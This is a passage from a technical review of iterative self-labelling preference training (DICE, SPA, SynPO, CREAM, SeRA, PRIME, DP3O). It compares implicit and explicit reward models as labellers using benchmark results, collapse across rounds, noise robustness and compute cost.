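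That result counts against the assumption that every bias compounds, but it doesn't reproduce a bootstrapping loop because the judge stayed the same in both rounds. In DICE or SPA, the biased student would become the next labeller. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that compared two answers and stated its preference in text. With the same model as judge, and its bias coming only from the instruction, the normally trained student rarely preferred the target animal more than the swapped student did. Labels from log-probabilities may therefore transmit hidden preferences more easily than written verdicts, but the researchers describe the second experiment as preliminary.

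### Four rounds of improvement, with outside help

Other loops have run longer without falling. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a method called SynPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four rounds. It doesn't rank two samples from the same model. Each round has these steps:

1. Train a copy of the initial model to rewrite the current model's answers so that they resemble 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo.
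2. Generate 50,000 new prompts from random keywords.
3. Let the current model answer them, and let the copy from step 1 rewrite the answers.
4. Pair each rewritten answer, as winner, with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, as loser.
5. Keep the pairs to which a separate scoring model gives a wide gap, and add them to the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train the initial model again on the accumulated pairs.

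Two other loops served as baselines. One used a prompted judge trained on 16,000 grading examples from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other ranked five samples with the same scoring models that SynPO uses as filters. All three loops trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO that works without a reference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
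|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SynPO | 6.6 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| | Trained judge | 6.6 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| | External ranking | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | SynPO | 5.4 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| | Trained judge | 5.4 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| | External ranking | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

The trained judge's steady rise shows that self-labelling doesn't have to fail at round 3, as it did in the DICE experiments, where the judge had no training in grading. That training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the loss function and the starting models also differed.

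Most of SynPO's gain can be traced to GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the 18,000 seed answers. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on those answers and then ran one round of preference training with them as winners, the win rate rose 19.2 points to 24.6%. SynPO gained 26.7 points in four rounds. The filters also add outside information. Dong and colleagues describe ArmoRM, the scoring model they used for Llama 3, as Llama 3 itself, but according to Chen and colleagues it had been trained on about a million preference pairs.

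Other measures also give a less favourable picture than AlpacaEval 2. SynPO's Arena-Hard scores peaked at round 3 and then fell from 24.1 to 22.8 for Mistral and from 32.5 to 31.4 for Llama 3. Mistral's MT-Bench scores also peaked at round 3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's accuracy fell from 34.72 to 25.26 after three rounds and recovered only to 31.08 after the fourth, while Llama 3's rose from 51.93 to 55.72. Dong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker filter, PairRM, which let more wrong solutions through. Mistral's win rate did not reflect its loss in mathematics.

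### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Zephyr lost most of its gains in the third round even though half of that round's pairs were replayed seed pairs. Resetting the length penalty in every round didn't prevent the drop either. Both remedies may have delayed it, but this is untested because Chen and colleagues ran no third round without them.

Fresh prompts are easy to supply, but they haven't been shown to keep the gains going. The plain loop in the CREAM experiments used them and still collapsed for Llama 2, so they aren't enough to prevent collapse. Measuring their effect would require running the same loop once with old prompts and once with new ones, and none of DICE, SPA, CREAM or SynPO was set up for that comparison. Dong and colleagues did vary the source of the prompts, in a single round with 20,000 of them. Llama 3 had a win rate of 24.3 with SynPO's own prompts and 23.8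 with UltraFeedback's, so the source mattered little as long as the prompts were reasonable.

SeRA blends the rewards of two rounds, but this changes about 3% of the selected pairs, so it can hardly prevent a collapse. SeRA also ran only two rounds with self-labelled pairs, too few to reach the point where DICE failed.

The best controlled evidence is for softening every label. Wang and colleagues compared CREAM, which does this, with the same loop without softening on two models, and the improvement was largest where the plain loop did worst. They also ran five preference rounds and report that softening helped prevent degeneration. SPA's milder version, which softens a tenth of the labels, added less than a point. But softening limits the harm from wrong labels without correcting them. On Llama 2, CREAM finished only 1.2 points above the fine-tuned model, while external labels added 10.

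SynPO retrains the initial model each round, which should limit drift in the weights because each new model is only one training run away from the original. Dong and colleagues don't test this retraining separately from the GPT-4 Turbo answers, so how much it contributes to the result is unknown.

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and in DICE's results it helps more than either of the method's two additions. Ending after round 2 instead of round 3 avoids a drop of almost 7 points, compared with gains of 5.56 from the length penalty and 2.60 from replay in Zephyr's first round. It is hard to know when to stop because the training loss and the model's confidence both reflect agreement with its own labels, so they can keep improving while the answers get worse. Chen and colleagues found the drop by running AlpacaEval 2 after each round, which requires an outside judge.

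A developer could hold back some seed pairs and check after each round how often the implicit reward still ranks the preferred response higher. With 500 held-back pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so this check would detect a fall to 64% but not one to 68%. For SPA, 500 pairs would be a quarter of its labels, and removing them would weaken the first DPO round, on which all the later labels depend.

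## Does the implicit reward label better or worse than an external reward model?

The DICE, SPA and SeRA papers each compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, and the implicit reward did better on almost every measure. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found the opposite in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Higher is better in every row of the table, but the rows use different scales.

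| Test | Implicit reward learned from | Explicit model learned from | Measure | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 60,000 pairs | the same pairs | Agreement with GPT-4o, % | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| DICE | 60,000 pairs | 555,000 pairs | Agreement with GPT-4o, % | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| SPA | 2,000 pairs | about 500,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.39 | 11.87 |
| SPA | 2,000 pairs | about 500,000 pairs | MT-Bench | 6.94 | 6.98 |
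| SeRA, helpfulness and harmlessness | the dataset's own pairs | separate training | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| SeRA, TL;DR summaries | the dataset's own pairs | separate training | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge | 62.7 | 59.5 |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai's test | pairs for 4,700 prompts | the same pairs | Win rate, reward model as judge | 66.76 | 72.69 |

When the implicit reward and the explicit reward model are trained on the same preference pairs, comparing them tests which kind of reward makes better use of the labels. When the explicit model is trained on other data, the comparison also tests how well that data suits the task.

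### Agreement with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues computed the implicit reward from Zephyr-7B-beta and the fine-tuned model it was trained from. They trained an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned model and UltraFeedback pairs as Zephyr, using the OpenRLHF library's recommended settings. They also tested a reward model that OpenRLHF's maintainers had trained on 555,000 pairs. Each reward's choices were compared with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of answers from DICE's first Zephyr round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 349 pairs, the OpenRLHF maintainers' model on 328 and the model trained on UltraFeedback on 312.

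Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. If the samples were independent, the implicit reward's lead would be 1.4 standard errors over the larger model and 2.5 over the same-data model. But the labellers judged the same pairs, so the standard error of each lead depends on how often the two labellers disagreed, since exactly one of them matches GPT-4o whenever they choose different winners. Chen and colleagues don't report this rate. If the implicit reward and the larger model differed on 20% of pairs, the lead would be 2.1 standard errors, and if they differed on 30%, it would be 1.7.

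The choice of pairs matters more than the sample size. The 500 pairs came from DICE's training dataset, which pairs the best and worst of sixteen answers according to the implicit reward, so they were easy to separate using that reward. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward's agreement with PairRM was 8 points higher on the pairs with the largest margins than on those with the smallest, a bigger difference than either lead in the DICE test. Some of these pairs would be easy for any labeller, so the selection probably helped all three, but it likely helped the implicit reward most. Pairs drawn at random from the sixteen answers would have made a fairer test.

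Chen and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on its own model's answers, while explicit models do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data are plentiful. They measured only agreement and didn't run the DICE loop with either reward model's labels, so their comparison doesn't show which labels train the better chat model.

### Full training loops

Kim and colleagues compared trained models by running SPA's loop with PairRM's labels and without the noise handling. This version scored 11.87, while SPA without noise handling scored 14.41, so the labels account for 2.54 points of the 3.52-point gap between full SPA and the PairRM version. Chance is a less likely explanation because the lowest of SPA's three two-round runs with different seed pairs scored 13.77.

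PairRM's labels probably lengthened the answers much less than SPA's did. SPA without noise handling had a raw win rate of 19.91, well above its length-controlled rate, while PairRM's raw rate of 9.46 was below its length-controlled rate. On MT-Bench, PairRM scored 6.98, in the middle of the range for SPA's three versions (6.86 to 7.09). PairRM led until SPA without the decoupled detector overtook it in the third round.

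Kim and colleagues attribute SPA's lead to distribution shift. PairRM stays fixed while the model's answers move away from PairRM's training data, whereas the implicit reward changes with the model. In support, they note that the two loops scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round and separated in the second. Their separate second-round test, which used the same starting model for every labeller, only partly fits this explanation. PairRM's labels gave a smaller gain than SPA's but still added 3 points, so they remained useful after one round of training had changed the model.

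PairRM was also a weaker baseline than its 500,000 training pairs suggest. About two-thirds of them are comparisons of summaries (179,000) or come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (161,000), and neither source closely resembles UltraFeedback's instructions. UltraFeedback supplied a minority of the pairs. SPA's implicit reward was trained on only 2,000 pairs, but they came from the same collection as the prompts it later labeled.

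The SeRA result depends on more than the labels. Ko and colleagues compared SeRA with online AI feedback, in which a separate labeller judges new answers while the model trains. The labeller was a reward model based on Mistral 7B that scored high on RewardBench, and the model being trained was the much smaller TinyLlama. On the summaries, TinyLlama scored 59.5 with the reward model's labels, no better than the 59.7 it scored with ordinary DPO.

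SeRA, however, also removes the seed pairs with the smallest margins. That filter alone put it 0.8 points ahead of online AI feedback on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and 1.5 points ahead on the summaries. The self-labelled pairs added 0.7 and 1.7 points. About half of SeRA's lead on each dataset came from filtering the seed pairs. A direct test of the labels would apply the same filter and then have the external reward model label the new pairs.

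### Two rewards from the same labels

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why iterative DPO usually beats ordinary DPO even when both start from the same preference data. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, so labelling new answers with it should not add any. They suspected that part of the advantage came from labelling with an explicit reward model.

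To test this, they needed preferences they could compute exactly, so they trained a Mistral 7B reward model on Anthropic's single-turn conversations and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward to relabel the training pairs with Bradley-Terry probabilities and, later, to judge the finished models. They then trained two copies of a fine-tuned Pythia model on the relabelled pairs. One became an explicit reward model, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, and the other was trained with DPO and supplied an implicit reward.

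The explicit model predicted the true preference probabilities more closely. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers, for every number tested. The full loop had three rounds, each using a third of the prompts, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia wrote eight answers per prompt. The final score averages two win rates under the gold reward, one against the fine-tuned model and one against the dataset's preferred answers.

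| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.26 |
| Loop with implicit labels | 66.76 |
| Loop with explicit labels | 72.69 |
| Loop with explicit labels as probabilities | 74.25 |

The loop gained 9.43 points over ordinary DPO with explicit labels and 3.50 with implicit labels, so the better labeller accounts for the remaining 5.93. The last row uses the explicit model's estimated probability that each answer wins, instead of reducing it to a winner and a loser.

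*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* takes a similar view of iterative DPO and recommends using an explicit reward model in the loop.

#### How fair was the test?

Zhang and colleagues state in the main text that all the controlled experiments used the same learning rate and batch size, but their appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 for DPO, and 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 for the explicit model. With one pair per prompt, a single pass over 4,700 pairs is about 73 DPO steps, at a tenth of the explicit model's learning rate. The implicit reward may have done worse partly because DPO was undertrained.

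Another weakness of the comparison of probabilities is that Zhang and colleagues leave β out when they define the implicit preference model. At their setting of β = 0.05, this multiplies every margin by 20, so a predicted probability of 60% would rise to more than 99.9%. If they scored the model this way, its poor fit could be an artefact. The omission doesn't affect the choice of best and worst answers, because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

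The gold reward model is also similar to the explicit model, since both compute one number from a language model's final hidden state. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model judge's preferences as the ground truth. The explicit model matched those preferences 82.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a smaller judge trained for the task and 52.2% for one that was only prompted. The test did not include an implicit reward, so it shows that explicit models can learn another kind of preference, but not that they learn it better than DPO does.

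#### Learning random labels

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models for three passes, using the same learning rate for both rewards. They chose the winner in each training pair by coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. The DPO model's training loss fell almost to zero, which means it had memorised the random labels. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing, about 0.69 per pair. On untouched validation pairs, the DPO model's loss rose because it had become confident about preferences that didn't exist.

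Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the output layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the explicit model and 103 million in DPO's language model, where every token contributes separately to the reward. But both models also have more than a billion other weights, which could in principle memorise labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how quickly each kind of reward fits labels than about what it can represent.

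The choice between the two matters for bootstrapping because the implicit reward keeps training on its own labels. If it mislabels a pair by chance, DPO can memorise the error and carry it into the next round's reward. An external reward model never trains on those pairs.

### Why the results conflict

The number of seed pairs probably explains part of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. The latter prove that a preference model fitted to n pairs has an average error, measured as a squared distance between predicted and true preference probabilities, of at most

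2 log(|F|/δ) / n,

where F is the set of models that training can choose from and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A more flexible kind of reward has a larger F and needs more pairs for the same guarantee. Going from 4,700 pairs to UltraFeedback's 60,000 shrinks the bound almost thirteenfold, so a disadvantage that is visible in the small experiment could be negligible in the large one. Zhang and colleagues say that for real networks the formula shows only how the error scales.

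By this reasoning, an explicit reward model trained on SPA's 2,000 pairs should label better than the implicit reward, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one. The closest comparison is in Lee and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 with 611 labelled pairs. SSRM, which trains a separate reward model and then trains it further on its own labels, scored 14.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.4 for SPA. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is about one standard error.

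How well an external reward model suits the task seems to matter more than how many pairs it learned from. In the CREAM experiments, a reward model that used the correct answers to training questions raised Llama 2's accuracy, while the implicit reward's labels lowered it. PairRM did poorly in SPA's loop on Mistral, but its labels greatly improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Implicit rewards that Yuan, Li and colleagues trained on a large set of graded mathematics solutions beat six openly available reward models at reranking. Preference data from the task can make an implicit reward better than a much larger general reward model.

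The choice of judge could also favour different labellers in different experiments. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so an implicit reward learned only from them should do well when GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, while the 555,000-pair model and PairRM learned from a wider mixture of preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a reward model of the same form as the explicit labeller, which could favour that labeller. This is less of a concern in SeRA's test, because Claude 3 judged the answers and had not produced the labels, but SeRA's filter makes the result hard to interpret.

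The studies also disagree about answers far from the training data. Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed reward model gets worse as the policy moves, and Chen and colleagues think that a DPO model judges its own answers well. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the explicit model judged generated answers better. Both sides could be right if the implicit reward has the advantage of being closer to the current answers, while the explicit model has the advantage of having learned the preferences more cleanly. Which advantage is larger would depend on how far the policy has moved, which none of the four studies measured.

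The evidence supports using the implicit reward over a general-purpose reward model that doesn't fit the task, but not the stronger claim that the implicit reward gets more out of a given set of labels than an explicit model would. Only Chen and colleagues' 500 pairs favour that claim, and they used the implicit reward to choose those pairs.

### Frozen errors and moving errors

A frozen reward model makes the same mistakes in every round, while the implicit reward's mistakes change as the model trains. In the idealised loop, the two sets of mistakes can still compound at exactly the same speed.

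Suppose a frozen model gives each answer the score r + e, where r is the true reward and e is an error. If every round reaches DPO's exact optimum and resets the reference, then t rounds give

π_t ∝ π₀ · exp(t(r + e)/β).

The true reward and the error are both counted t times. If the frozen score is the implicit reward of the first DPO round, β log(π₀/π_init), the formula becomes π_init · (π₀/π_init)^(t+1). An implicit reward with a moving reference gives the same result, so updating the labeller makes no difference in the ideal case, because each update reproduces the same reward. With a fixed reference, as in SPA, the exponent doubles each round, and errors grow faster than they would under a frozen model.

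The practical differences come from where the errors lie. A frozen reward model can overrate an answer that the policy almost never writes. Suppose a flawed answer starts with a probability of 0.2% and a good one has the other 99.8%. If the reward model scores the flawed answer 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, each ideal round multiplies the flawed answer's odds by e² ≈ 7.4.

| Ideal round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
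|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the flawed answer | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 45% | 86% |

A developer who checked the model after two rounds might notice little. The flaw would take longer to appear in a real loop, because the reward model can only promote answers that are among the samples. With sixteen samples, this answer would appear for about 3% of prompts in the first round.

The implicit reward's errors appear sooner than an external reward model's. It overrates answers that DPO has already made more likely, so the policy writes them from the start. DICE's length bias, for instance, was already in the first self-labelled dataset. The errors are therefore more urgent, but also easier to catch if someone looks at the pairs.

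#### Over-optimisation of an explicit model

A frozen labeller fails most clearly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels. They reversed 30% or 45% of the preferences in the seed data and trained the explicit model on the altered data. The table gives the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model under the gold reward, so 50 means no change.

| Reversed labels | Ordinary DPO | Loop, round 1 | Loop, round 2 | Loop, round 3 |
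|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.62 | 53.04 | 78.01 | 84.30 |
| 30% | 65.96 | 53.42 | 57.56 | 67.21 |
| 45% | 52.10 | 24.42 | 18.65 | 16.76 |

With 45% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO hardly changed the model, but the loop made it much worse, and each further round added to the damage. Random errors in the seed pairs mostly cancel when DPO trains on them directly. A reward model trained on those pairs learns little about the true preference, but it still scores every answer, so it applies any accidental preferences it has learned consistently across thousands of new pairs. Choosing the best and worst of eight answers then selects for those preferences. Training on the resulting pairs moves the model a long way in an arbitrary direction, which usually makes a reasonable model's answers worse.

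The experiment has no matching loop with an implicit labeller. The closest comparison is Ko and colleagues' test of SeRA, in which the model still beat its starting point 66.1% of the time with 40% of the labels reversed. That test used a different model, judge and training set, and it kept filtered seed pairs in every round, so the two results don't show which labeller is more robust to noise.

With clean labels, the explicit loop improved in all three rounds, but this doesn't prove that frozen rewards keep improving a model for longer than implicit ones. Zhang and colleagues started from a model without preference training, so their three rounds correspond to DICE's initial DPO round and the two rounds after it, before DICE's scores fell. Dong and colleagues' baseline with external ranking went four rounds without a fall, but it gained only 5 points on Mistral and 9 on Llama 3.

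#### Over-optimisation of an implicit reward

DICE lost most of its gains in the third round, and self-labelling lowered Llama 2's accuracy from the first round on. Freezing the implicit reward may not prevent such declines, since Zephyr's raw win rate fell when Chen and colleagues trained it on fixed scores with untuned PPO.

SeRA blends the rewards from two rounds to guard against bias, but both rewards come from the same chain of models. If both models' rewards are too high for long responses, their average will be too, so averaging can't replace a label from an external reward model.

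### Correcting the implicit reward with outside labels

A developer can keep the form of the implicit reward and still correct it with outside information in every round. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) does this for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a solution is right. Its method, PRIME, separates the model that writes solutions (the policy) from the model that supplies the implicit reward (the scorer). Both begin as copies of the same fine-tuned model. Each training step runs as follows:

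1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks every solution and gives it o = 1 if it is right and o = 0 if it is wrong.
3. The scorer computes its implicit reward, r_φ(y) = β log [π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], for each solution and trains to predict the result of the check. Its loss is −[o log σ(r_φ(y)) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(r_φ(y)))].
4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the result of the check, combined with the scorer's reward for each token.

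The loss in step 3 pushes the log-probability of a solution under the scorer up or down in proportion to β[o − σ(r_φ(y))]. Suppose the scorer gives a solution a reward of 2, which means it predicts an 88% chance that the solution is right. The loss then pushes a right solution up with a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one down with a weight of 0.88, so the scorer's most confident mistakes receive the largest corrections. DICE and SPA have no equivalent of the outcome label o. They take their labels from the implicit reward alone, so a confident mistake becomes a training target.

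Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The paper also compares the updated scorer with a frozen one. The frozen scorer scored the policy's solutions well at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy over-optimised it. The updated scorer became more accurate during training. This matches Kim and colleagues' argument about distribution shift, except that PRIME's scorer improves because it is updated using checks of whether the new solutions are correct.

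The policy also trains on the checks directly, so the implicit reward accounts for only part of the 15.1%. The method also depends on labels that are easy to get and nearly always correct, which open-ended chat doesn't have. The closest equivalent would be to have people or a strong judge label a few of the model's new answers each round, then retrain the implicit reward on them. DICE's replay is a weaker form of this because it reuses outside labels on old answers by other models, so it can't flag new bad habits in the model's own answers.

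### What each labeller costs

The implicit reward doesn't require training another network, but it takes two passes to score each answer, while an explicit reward model takes one. DICE's 160,000 answers per round therefore take 320,000 passes with the implicit reward and 160,000 with an explicit model of the same size. Training that model on 60,000 pairs takes the equivalent of roughly another 360,000 scoring passes, if a training pass uses as much compute as three scoring passes and answers have similar lengths.

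| Scoring passes, or their equivalent, by the end of | Implicit reward | Explicit model, including its training |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 320,000 | 520,000 |
| Round 2 | 640,000 | 680,000 |
| Round 3 | 960,000 | 840,000 |

By this estimate, the explicit model starts to need less compute only in the third round, when DICE's scores had already fallen. If the system stores the probabilities the model computes while writing its answers, the implicit reward needs only one extra pass per answer and takes less compute in every round.

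Measured times suggest that neither labeller takes up most of the running time. In SPA, generating answers, labelling them and training each took one to two hours per 10,000 prompts on four A6000 GPUs. In Zhang and colleagues' much smaller experiment on the same hardware, ordinary DPO took 0.92 hours and the three-round loop with an explicit labeller took 2.67 hours. Training an explicit reward model and using it on the seed pairs added about 0.6 hours to ordinary DPO, so the reward model accounts for perhaps a quarter of the loop's time.

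The cost of labels varies much more. An explicit model trained on the seed pairs needs no further labels, and neither does a published reward model. PairRM's users pay nothing for its 500,000 training pairs, although the pairs cost a great deal to collect. The implicit reward therefore saves labelling money mainly where no published reward model suits the task. Calling a commercial model for every label is expensive. Ko and colleagues cite a cost of $34,000 for GPT-4's annotations in one method, Direct Nash Optimization.

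Zhang and colleagues also propose DP3O, which uses an explicit model without a loop. It trains the explicit model on the seed pairs, uses it to estimate how likely each winner was to win, and runs DPO once on a mixture of these estimates and the original labels. If the explicit model gives the winner a 70% chance and the two sources have equal weight, the target is 85%. DP3O took 1.55 hours, 42% less than the three-round loop with explicit labels, and scored 67.95, compared with 72.69 for that loop and 66.76 for the loop with implicit labels. In this small experiment, one round with better labels on old answers did about as well as three rounds of bootstrapping with implicit labels.

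On Llama 3 8B, DP3O reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO. DICE started from the same DPO baseline and reached 27.55% after two rounds. DP3O gained about one point by using the old labels better, while DICE gained more than nine with new answers, a length penalty and replay. However, Chen and colleagues chose DICE's settings on this benchmark. The two methods could be combined by training an explicit reward model on DICE's seed pairs and using it to label the same sixteen answers per prompt, which would need no new human labels.
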